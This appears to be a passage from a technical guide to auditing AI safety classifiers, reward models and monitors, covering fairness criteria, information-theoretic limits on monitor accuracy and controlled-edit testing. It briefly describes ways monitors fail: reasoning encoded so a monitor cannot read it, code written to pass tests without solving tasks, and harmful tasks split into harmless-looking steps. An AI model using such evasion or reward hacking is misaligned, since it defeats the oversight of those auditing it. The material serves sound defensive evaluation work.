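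Other policies don't settle whether the score should respond to a feature. The hate rule for Google's ShieldGemma prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so a reclaimed slur could fall under either part. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it. When a policy is unclear, the auditor should ask its owner for a decision. Until the owner decides, the audit can report how the feature affects the score without calling the effect right or wrong.

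A clear policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Chance and Chang tested the four systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. None of the eight reliably matched the judgments of annotators from the targeted communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

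Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute for a policy because their definitions of S differ, and an auditor who uses a benchmark's labels also adopts its definition of harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven existing benchmarks into one test. The class to flag is immoral actions in one benchmark, harmful prompts in another, and statements that human raters found toxic towards a group in a third.

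### Features that matter only in some contexts

Some features belong on both the list of features the score should respond to and the list of those it should ignore. The word "gay" is harmless when a man uses it to describe himself, but it can be what makes an insult an attack on a group. Such features need a separate entry for each context. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a self-description must not change the score, while the score for an insult must respond to whether it attacks people for their sexuality.

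The requirement for self-descriptions has the form T ⊥⊥ V | W, where W is the context. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, discusses conditions of this form and warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of W. If W includes the mechanism by which a system discriminates, the test will not detect the discrimination. For example, if a filter treats any mention of a same-sex partner as sexual content, an auditor who compares only texts with the same "sexual content" label would miss the problem.

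In these contexts, simple models of harm flag harmless text and miss harmful text. In Hu's test, the general-purpose models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a benign self-disclosure, while OLMo-2-7B passed an exclusionary statement that contained no explicit slur. These two kinds of error can cancel out in an average, so the auditor has to check each context separately.

Dialect should never affect the score, but research on it shows the same danger. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with identical answers. Eight models had an average score gap statistically distinguishable from zero. Across the models, the standard version scored 0.43 points higher on algorithm problems, but the African American version scored 0.14 points higher on planning problems. The effects were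 small relative to the spread of the gaps. The other two models had no clear average gap but, like the xor filter, could still respond to dialect in individual cases.

Developers also have to decide how the score should respond to dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models generally prefer responses in White Mainstream English, even when the prompt is in African American Language. A developer might want the score to ignore dialect, or to favour responses in the user's dialect. The reported behaviour would be a fault under either specification.

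### Target features and spoiler features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly a reward model responds to target features, which its developers intended it to learn, and to spoiler features, which it may pick up by accident. The study used a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 response pairs, in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless response. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the other 17 were spoilers.

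Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to the scores:

score = α_i + Σ β_τ × (1 if the response has feature τ, otherwise 0) + error

The constant α_i is specific to pair i and accounts for whatever the two responses share, such as the prompt. The coefficient β_τ, called the feature's imprint, is the average difference in score associated with having the feature when the other labelled features are equal. It can be estimated only from pairs in which exactly one response has the feature.

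They compared two versions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one trained without the Anthropic data and one trained with it. These are some of the imprints, including figures from the appendix of an earlier version, *SEAL* (2024):

| Feature of the response | Without the data | With the data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
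| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Manipulative | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Scores from the second version ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so an imprint of 2.09 is substantial. Training had the intended effect on harmlessness, but the imprint of eloquence was still about three quarters as large as that of helpfulness. The imprint of manipulation hardly changed. However, the regression also includes harmlessness, which may account for much of the penalty on manipulative responses, so this result doesn't show that manipulation is a blind spot.

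The division into targets and spoilers reflects the dataset's purpose, and a safety auditor would divide the features differently. Honesty, manipulation and breaches of privacy all count as spoilers here, but a safety score must respond to all three. Revel and colleagues themselves treat the new penalty for breaking privacy as desirable. The imprints are also associations, so an auditor has to edit a feature to find out whether the feature itself moves the score.

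After training on the data, the model ranked the response that people had chosen higher in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. The 26% it got wrong included 8% that the earlier version had got right.

### Three fairness criteria

The best-known use of these ideas on deployed scores is in fairness research, where V is an attribute such as race or sex. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

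Each side was appealing to a different criterion. *Classification* reduces the dozens of proposed criteria to three:

- **Independence**, T ⊥⊥ V: the score has the same distribution in every group, so it is ancillary for the group.
- **Separation**, T ⊥⊥ V | S: the score has the same distribution in every group among harmful texts, and again among harmless ones. For a flag, this means equal recall and equal false-alarm rates.
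- **Sufficiency**, S ⊥⊥ V | T: texts with the same score are equally likely to be harmful, whichever group they come from.

ProPublica's complaint was about separation, and Northpointe's defence was about sufficiency. Independence, separation and sufficiency all use the notation that Dawid applied to statistical sufficiency and ancillarity. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) lists predictive fairness among the notation's later uses. A blind spot, as defined earlier, is a feature for which independence holds and the sufficiency criterion fails.

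Sufficiency in this sense requires only that the group add no information about harm once the score is known, while sufficiency for the whole input requires this of everything in the text. Suppose the medical answers come in English and Spanish, with the same mix of doses and tones in each. The tone filter then satisfies all three fairness criteria for language, but it still misses a third of the harmful answers in each language because it ignores the dose.

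### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a filter has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 in two languages, so it satisfies separation. In language A 10% of messages are harmful, and in language B 30% are. For 1,000 messages in each language:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless and flagged | 90 | 70 |
| All flagged | 170 | 310 |
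| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 77% |

A flag means something different in each language, so sufficiency fails. Independence fails too, since the filter flags 17% of messages in A and 31% in B. The general formula for precision, with p for the share of messages that are harmful, is

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)]

If recall and the false-alarm rate are equal across groups and neither is zero, precision must vary with p. To reach 77% precision in language A without losing recall, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate there to 2.6%, which would violate separation.

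The same conflict arises with other numbers. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when S is yes-or-no and harm rates differ between groups, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold. Independence and separation can both hold only if the score carries no information about harm, and separation and sufficiency can both hold only if it predicts harm perfectly. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study relaxed versions of separation and sufficiency.

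Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, because if the two groups' data differ at all, they always differ on some comparison outside the checklist. Nobody may care about that comparison, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds, but it does mean that an auditor needs a reason for choosing a criterion.

One argument for independence is that groups may have an equal claim to something, such as being heard on a platform. Independence also requires no harm labels, which helps when the labels are unreliable. But equal flag rates can cause many errors when harm rates differ. If 10% of messages in language A and 30% in language B are harmful, a filter that flags 20% of messages in each will be wrong in at least half of its flags in A and miss at least a third of the harmful messages in B.

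Separation draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes. People who write harmless messages can reasonably complain if the filter flags such messages more often in their language than in another. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) rejects separation as "fundamentally unhelpful", partly because an imperfect calibrated score can't achieve it when base rates differ between groups. *Classification* accepts that even an optimal score will generally violate separation, but argues that measuring the gap in error rates gives developers an incentive to collect better data and build better models.

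Sufficiency lets a reviewer treat a score of 0.7 the same way whichever group the text came from. *Classification* notes that ordinary training often approximately achieves it, so requiring it may change little. Sufficiency also permits large differences in error rates between groups.

For a feature on the must-not list, separation is usually the most useful of the three, provided the labels are good. It compares texts with the same harm label and, unlike precision, doesn't depend on what share of the test set is harmful. A filter with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has 89% precision on a benchmark like Hu's, where half the texts are harmful, but only 7% on a platform where 1% of messages are.

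*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) gives an example of unequal recall. It tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts requesting misinformation in many languages. The classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, but often more than 30–50% in other languages. Every prompt was meant to count as harmful, so different harm rates can't explain the gap. Many prompts didn't fit the classifier's harm categories, which may explain why it missed so many overall, but not why it did so much worse in Igbo.

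Unequal flag rates alone are harder to interpret. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of web sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. This violates independence. But the sample included only sentences that at least one other filter had already flagged, and without harm labels for both groups, we can't tell whether separation also fails.

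### When the labellers share the blind spot

Testing separation, testing sufficiency and measuring missing information all require labels for S. Suppose the people labelling the medical answers overlook doses and call an answer harmful only if its tone is alarming. Their labels match the tone filter's flags exactly, so the filter appears to have perfect recall and precision and no missing information. A filter that correctly flagged every answer with a dangerous dose or an alarming tone would be only 75% accurate against these labels. An auditor relying on them would recommend the worse filter, and more labels from the same people wouldn't help.

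SEAL may contain a real example. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences agreed with the human choices on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. People may have mislabelled those pairs, or the two AI models may share a blind spot. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and Revel and colleagues warn of circularity when language models assess other language models. The quality of their feature labels also varied. When they repeated the labelling on 1% of the data with two smaller models, agreement was high for harmlessness, but some of the labels for eloquence and sentiment were entirely uncorrelated.

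Adding a second AI judge doesn't help if both make the same mistakes. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items under the benchmarks' own policies. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.89 and 0.87 against the existing labels and 0.92 against each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good evidence that the labels follow the policies as these models interpret them, but weaker evidence that neither model missed anything important.

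Developers can also be too quick to blame the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier, attributes many of the classifier's false alarms to debatable labels and infers that the true false-alarm rate is lower than the benchmark figure. That may be right, but rechecking only the cases where the classifier and the labels disagree will miss every case where both are wrong.

Recruiting labellers from the affected group helps with some errors but may not produce a single right answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 21 members of targeted communities judged posts containing any of three slurs. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.06 and 0.21 for each slur. Asking annotators to assume that the post's author belonged to the group barely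 raised agreement. For such posts, the auditor could define S as the share of annotators who would report the post, and test whether the score tracks that share.

Doses are easier because the auditor can separate the facts from the judgment. A pharmacist can extract the drug, the amount and the patient's age from each answer and compare them with a reference table, without first deciding whether the answer seems harmful. Mistakes will remain, but they are less likely to be the same ones the filter makes.

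## Checking whether the input contains the safety information at all

Suppose a user's question gives the patient's age, the chatbot's answer gives the dose, and the safety filter receives only the answer. "Take 500 mg every six hours" could be ordinary advice for an adult or an overdose for a toddler, but the filter has to give it the same score in both cases. Training can't fix this, because the age isn't in the filter's input.

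An auditor should check whether the input contains the safety information before testing the filter, because later tests can be misleading if it doesn't. For example, if the filter's input leaves out the user's age, editing the age in the question won't change the score, and the filter will seem to be at fault. Measuring how much safety information is lost between the input and the score can make the filter look better than it is, because the score can't lose information that the input never had. In the extreme case, the input X has the same distribution whether or not the case is harmful (S), so X ⊥⊥ S. The whole input is then ancillary for harm, as is every score T computed from it, and I(S; X | T) is zero however useless the filter is.

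### A limit that holds for every monitor

The total variation (TV) distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Let P₁ be the distribution of inputs in harmful cases and P₀ the distribution in acceptable cases. If a monitor flags the set of inputs A, its recall is P₁(A) and its success rate on acceptable cases is 1 − P₀(A). Therefore:

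balanced accuracy = ½ [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)]

= ½ + ½ [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

The last line follows because TV is the largest such difference over all sets A. Deciding partly at random doesn't help, since that only averages the results of fixed rules. A monitor reaches the limit if it flags exactly the inputs that are more probable in harmful cases than in acceptable ones.

For example, suppose a privacy tool deletes every number from the medical answers in the earlier table before they reach the filter, which leaves the tone but not the dose. There are now two possible inputs:

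| Input | Share of harmful answers | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1/3 | 1 |
| Alarming | 2/3 | 0 |

The total variation distance (TV) is 2/3, so the limit is ½ + ⅓, or 83.3%. The tone filter reaches this limit, with a recall of two thirds and no false alarms. Flagging every answer or none gives 50%, and flagging only the calm answers gives 16.7%.

Without the privacy tool, the filter also receives the dose, so TV is 1 and the limit is 100%. The tone filter's flags are the same as before, but it now falls 16.7 points short of the limit. Its developers should fix the filter in this case, and the privacy tool in the first case, where it removes the dose.

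Like the tone filter's missing information, the 83.3% limit depends on how common dangerous doses are in the audit distribution.

### Estimating the limit on real texts

Almost no long text appears twice in real data, so an auditor can't estimate the total variation distance (TV) by counting how often each text occurs. A monitor's balanced accuracy on fresh examples does give a lower bound. If it reaches 80%, the inequality implies that TV is at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. A monitor's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because a better monitor might succeed with the same input.

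To estimate the limit itself, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, use soft labels. A soft label η is the probability that a text is harmful given what the monitor receives. With p for the share of texts that are harmful, the lowest achievable balanced error is the average over all texts of

½ × min{ η/p, (1 − η)/(1 − p) }

In the example without numbers, p is ¾. An alarming answer has η = 1 and contributes 0. A calm one has η = ½ and contributes ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. Half the answers are calm, so the average is ⅙, which again gives a limit of 83.3%. If the soft labels are exact and p is known, 1,000 texts are enough to get an estimate within about 2 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability.

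Exact soft labels are hard to get. One approximation is the share of independent reviewers who judge a text harmful, but these reviewers must see exactly what the monitor receives. Ushio and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The people who labeled it saw the pictures at full size, while image classifiers get shrunken versions, which people are much less certain how to label. Similarly, if reviewers can open a patient's full record, their judgments will suggest a limit that no filter could reach from the answer alone.

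If the reviewers' percentages are distorted but still rank the texts correctly, the method corrects them by fitting a non-decreasing curve to ordinary yes-or-no labels. It can't help when all the reviewers overlook doses.

### How much of the available signal monitors use

Xu avoided the estimation problem by building a benchmark with a known distance. In each case, a user of a service shared by many customers asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. The monitor must decide whether that value belongs to the user or leaked from another customer.

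The benchmark covers 40 kinds of detail, each with a list of four equally plausible values. A program draws two values from a list and flips a fair coin to choose which one belongs to the user. The value in the answer therefore has the same distribution whether or not there is a leak, so TV is 0. To raise TV, the program draws some of the leaked values from the list for a different kind of detail, such as a blood type in place of an address. If it does this for 30% of leaks, TV is exactly 0.3 and the limit is 65%.

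At TV = 0, the nine language models that Xu tested performed at chance, which is the best possible result there. At TV = 1, a 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the right list scored 100%. The language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

Xu splits a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts. With BA for balanced accuracy:

1 − BA = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA)

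TV_H is the largest difference between harmful and acceptable inputs that any monitor in a chosen class can detect. The class might be monitors with ordinary knowledge of what addresses look like, for example. The irreducible part, ½(1 − TV), is due to the input, and no monitor can avoid it. The knowledge part, ½(TV − TV_H), is due to monitors in the class lacking relevant facts. The utilisation part is the remainder, which is due to signal that some monitor in the class could use but the audited monitor doesn't.

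The benchmark isolates each part in turn. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Leaked value | Limit | Models' average | Main cause of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random value from the right list | 50 | About 50 | Irreducible, 50 points |
| Value of the wrong kind | 100 | 60.9 | Utilisation, 39.1 points |
| Right kind, but a value that only the benchmark's program knows to be the sign of a leak | 100 | 49.8 | Knowledge, 50 points |

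Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind for the requested detail. Across the seven models tested on both versions, the average at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. The average at TV = 0 barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.2%, as expected, because an instruction can't supply information that the input lacks.

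Xu concludes that most of the shortfall does not come from a lack of capability. The gain from one sentence supports this, but 16.2 points remain unexplained. A model's capability also had no clear link to its gap, though only a strong link would be detectable with nine models. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may use more of the signal, but they face the same limit.

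### Facts that only a second run can settle

Whether an answer depended on another customer's data is a question about what would have happened if that data had been different. A single transcript, the record of one exchange, may not settle it. A second run can, if the operator repeats the request with the other customer's data changed and compares the answers. Xu tested both the extra evidence and an explicit rule for comparing it, on cases where one transcript has a TV of 0:

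| What the monitor received | Without a comparison rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Transcripts of two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

For the 50.4% result, each model had instructions to imagine the second run and compare its prediction with the first. The predicted value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among four values. Most often, the model repeated the value it had already seen. Extra reasoning did not make up for the missing input. Extra input without a rule for using it recovered less than half of the available accuracy.

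Longer transcripts don't help if the added text is unrelated to the leak. When Xu extended the exchanges from 2 turns to 64, results from a single transcript stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%. Monitors that were allowed to answer that they could not verify a case did so in only 12.6% of the undecidable ones. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98% of leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean sessions. An auditor therefore can't rely on a monitor to flag inadequate input.

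The same limit applies to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. If a model agrees with a user who is right, one transcript can't show whether it would also have agreed with the opposite view. Monitors scored 49.6% from one transcript and averaged 83.9% from two runs with a rule. Results with two runs ranged from 50% to 100%, so a second run that works well with one monitor may be useless with another.

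A second run also adds differences unrelated to safety, because language models often word the same answer differently. Monitors flagged 75.7% of clean sessions when they treated any difference as a sign of a leak, and 0.9% when they were told to compare only the requested detail.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes facts that can be established from a transcript, such as what a user asked about, from facts about how a model produced its answer. The study tests tools that turn a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes a text, into English explanations. The transcript and the model's weights determine the activations, so neither the activations nor the explanations can contain more information about the first kind of fact than the transcript does. The study found that the explanations contain much less. An AI judge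 had to pick the true description of a conversation from among similar false ones. Reading the transcript closed 92% to 100% of the gap between the judge's score with mismatched evidence and a perfect score. Reading the explanations closed 12% of the gap for one model and about 25% for another.

A hint in the prompt may not have caused the model's answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Denamganaï tested this by running the model again with the hint removed. A probe, a small model trained on the activations, could detect the hint's influence, but the English explanations never mentioned the hint. A monitor that reads only those explanations therefore lacks information that was present in the activations, like the filter that receives answers without numbers.

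### A flaw that two AI judges missed

It is easy to be wrong about what an input contains. The first version of Xu's benchmark used pairs of values written by hand to be equally plausible. Two leading language models checked all 40 kinds of detail and agreed that nobody could detect a leak from a single transcript.

In 25 of the 28 pairs where the values had a natural order, the leaked value was the larger or later one. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by flagging large values, without any information about the user.

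Replacing the handwritten pairs with random draws overturned three of Xu's findings. For example, monitors that received the user's true value but no comparison rule dropped from 90% to 68.2%, because many had been relying on size. An auditor who needs cases that the input can't settle should therefore randomly choose which value goes where, rather than ask people or AI judges whether the values look equally plausible.

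### Two ways to divide a monitor's errors

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Such a monitor might look for signs that a model is writing code to pass the known tests without solving the task.

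They compare the best possible monitor of the prompt and reasoning with the best possible monitor of the prompt alone. The gain in accuracy is at most √(2I), where I is the information that the reasoning adds about the misbehaviour, in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The gain is therefore zero if the reasoning adds no information, and at most about 12 percentage points if it adds 0.01 bits, though it may be much smaller.

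A real monitor can fall short of the best one in two ways. An information gap means the monitor wrongly predicts what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning is in a private code. Elicitation error means the monitor would misjudge the model's output even if it knew it. Anwar and colleagues measure both with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss of accuracy is at most √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

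The name "information gap" is confusing here, because it doesn't mean that the input lacks information. A coded message can contain everything the monitor needs. The two decompositions correspond roughly as follows:

| Problem | Xu | Anwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The input doesn't settle the question | Irreducible part | Errors of the best possible monitor |
| The monitor doesn't know how to interpret the input | Knowledge part | Information gap |
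| The monitor has what it needs but judges badly | Utilisation part | Elicitation error |

The first row is the closest match. The other two depend on which monitors Xu's class includes. For instance, the error from a monitor too small to judge a complicated program is elicitation error, but it belongs to the knowledge part if every monitor in the class is equally small. The parts of Xu's decomposition add up exactly to the shortfall, while the other decomposition gives only an upper bound.

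Separating the information gap from elicitation error is useful because they have different remedies. To reduce an information gap, developers can train the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs, or use the model itself as the monitor. To reduce elicitation error, they can use a more capable monitor, give it more time to reason, or ask it a better question. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to encode their reasoning. In Xu's test, adding one sentence produced a large gain, which fits this expectation.

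Training can also change what the reasoning contains. In two of three experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that training a model on task rewards alone made its reasoning less informative about its output and the monitor less accurate. Auditors may therefore need to check the input again after each round of training.

### Prompts with and without their responses

A more common question is whether a safety classifier should read only the user's prompt or also the response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, producing 41,944 usable pairs of prompts and responses. An AI judge labelled 3.66% of the pairs harmful, meaning that the response complied with a malicious request. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, the judge agreed with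 one human annotator 95% of the time and with another 93%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. The other 491 prompts led to harmful responses from some models and safe ones from others, so a classifier that reads only the prompt must mislabel some of those responses.

These counts also show that when harm is rare, balanced accuracy can be high even if most flags are wrong. A classifier that flagged exactly those 509 prompts would have a balanced accuracy of about 97.5%, the limit for any classifier that reads only these prompts. But only about 43% of its flags would be right, because the same prompts also led to about 2,000 safe responses. An operator who cares about false alarms should therefore also calculate the best achievable precision.

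Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts with their responses, then tested the classifiers on prompts with and without the responses. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.036 on their test set.

| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and response |
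|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Every classifier did better with the response, but the gains overstate how much information the response adds. None of the five classifiers was trained on prompts alone, so testing them without the response removed an input they had learned to use. Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.052 without the response, but LAYA scored 0.510 on the same prompts, so the prompts contain more information than Llama Guard 3 used. The best score with the response was 0.885, which is 0.375 above LAYA's score without it. That difference is a fairer upper estimate of the response's value, and training a classifier on prompts alone might reduce it further.

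The classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response results using only the first 30% of each response, so an operator could stop many harmful responses early.

### More to read, or a better monitor

An auditor can test for missing input by building pairs of cases that differ in safety but give the monitor identical input. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about images, includes pairs in which the user's later messages are identical but only one conversation opens with a message stating a harmful aim. A monitor that reads only the later messages can't exceed 50% accuracy on these pairs. The operator has to supply the first message, because a more capable monitor with the same input would have the same limit.

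Judging more input usually takes more computing power. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that judging responses together with their prompts roughly halved the rate of serious failures per query when people tried to break the safeguards, but used about 50% more computing power.

Reward models can lack necessary information too, for instance when they see only a program's output and not its code. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a reward model to judge a robot's progress from camera images, with two views of each scene because one object can hide another. It ranked over 80% of pairs of scenes correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalized scale. Accuracy fell for larger differences, even though these should be easier to detect. Krack and colleagues attribute this to scenes that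 look alike but have very different rewards, such as those just before and after an object slips from the robot's grip. A better camera angle or a model that picks up finer detail might help, but the accuracy figures don't show which.

Sometimes a monitor needs more input and also needs to get better at judging it. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests safety classifiers on harmful tasks divided into steps that each look harmless. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. Given all the steps, the best classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 27%. Three versions of another classifier, Qwen3Guard, flagged between 15% and 17%, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. *AgentHazard* suggests that the problem is their training data rather than their size.

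The medical filter reads only answers, so its developers should first add the patient's question to its input. If the filter still gives a toddler's overdose the same score as an adult's normal dose, they can show both inputs to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist can tell which dose is dangerous, the input contains enough information and the developers need to improve the filter.

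## Testing a named feature with controlled edits

Once the medical filter receives the patient's question along with the answer, its input contains enough information to judge a dose. To test whether the score responds to doses, an auditor can make a controlled edit, which changes only the dose in an answer, and compare the scores of the two versions.

Existing answers that contain dangerous doses may also differ from those with safe doses in another feature, such as tone, so comparing them would be easier than making controlled edits but might not isolate the effect of the dose. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for measuring what reward models respond to, gives the example of negative texts that get lower scores only because they have more typos.

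Pairs also make small effects easier to detect. Scores vary from answer to answer for many reasons unrelated to the dose, and most of that variation cancels when the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the two versions' scores correlate at 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45.

### The procedure

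1. Choose a feature from the lists of what must and must not change the score, and write down the expected effect before scoring anything. For example, a tenfold overdose must raise the harm score by at least 1 point.
2. Take real answers and write a second version of each that differs only in the feature. For doses, a program can replace "500 mg" with "5,000 mg". For tone or dialect, a person or a language model has to rewrite the text.
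3. Check the edit. A pharmacist who doesn't know which version is the original labels both. After a dose edit the harm label must change, and after a dialect edit it must not. The auditor also compares length, tone and fluency, and discards bad pairs before anyone sees the scores.
4. Score both versions with the same prompt and settings.
5. Subtract the original's score from the edited version's, and study all the differences as well as their average.

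The meaning of the result depends on the kind of edit:

| | Score moves | Score stays put |
|---|---|---|
| The edit makes the dose dangerous | The score responds, if it moved up | Blind spot |
| The edit changes only the dialect | Unwanted sensitivity | The score ignores dialect, as it should |

A pair with different harm labels and the same score is particularly good evidence of a blind spot.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

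Suppose the auditor edits the doses in 30 answers. The harm score rises by 0.25 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from −0.12 to 0.62, which includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the data are also compatible with an effect of 0.6, so they don't show that the filter ignores doses.

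*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful effect or that the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one. An equivalence test can distinguish between these cases. No test can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so the auditor sets a margin m and tries to show that the effect is smaller than m.

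Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to reject an average effect of −m or lower, and the other an average effect of m or higher. With d̄ for the average difference, s for the standard deviation of the differences and n for the number of pairs, the test statistics are:

t_L = (d̄ + m) / (s / √n)

t_U = (d̄ − m) / (s / √n)

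In a large sample at the 5% level, the auditor can claim equivalence if t_L is above 1.65 and t_U is below −1.65. This gives the same verdict as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. Together with the usual test for a difference, there are four possible outcomes. In these examples the margin is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1:

| Pairs | Average difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
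|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.56 | −0.12 to 0.62 | Undecided |
| 400 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.12 | No meaningful average effect |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.18 | A real effect, but too small to matter |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.70 | A real effect, and not a negligible one |

The margin should depend on how the score is used. For a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a lead of 0.2 points into a 55% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, which is barely better than a coin toss. For a filter, the margin might be the smallest rise in score that would push a typical overdose case across the threshold. Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That is a poor rule for a safety audit, because the team with the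 fewest test cases would get the widest margin.

### How many pairs

For a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.2, a 5% level and an 80% chance of success when the true effect is zero, the required number of pairs is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s² / m² = 8.57 × 1 / 0.04 ≈ 215

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failure, which is split between the two tests so that each may fail 10% of the time. Lakens's table gives 429 observations per group for two separate groups, and a paired design needs half that many pairs.

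*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 instead of 1.282, but 0.84 is the right figure only when just one test can fail. In this example, using it would give 155 pairs and only about a 60% chance of success.

Halving the margin to 0.1 quadruples the number of pairs needed, to about 857. The auditor also needs more pairs if the true effect isn't zero. For example, if the dose moves the score by 0.1 and the margin is 0.2, the test takes about 620 pairs, because the auditor has to distinguish an effect of 0.1 from one of 0.2.

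The calculation is simpler for a flag. Suppose 300 dose edits produce no change of flag. If the true flip rate were p, the probability of seeing no flips would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such edits flip the flag. In general, when no flips are seen, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of edits, which is known as the rule of three. If all 300 edits should have raised a flag, the lack of flips is strong evidence that the classifier is blind to dose.

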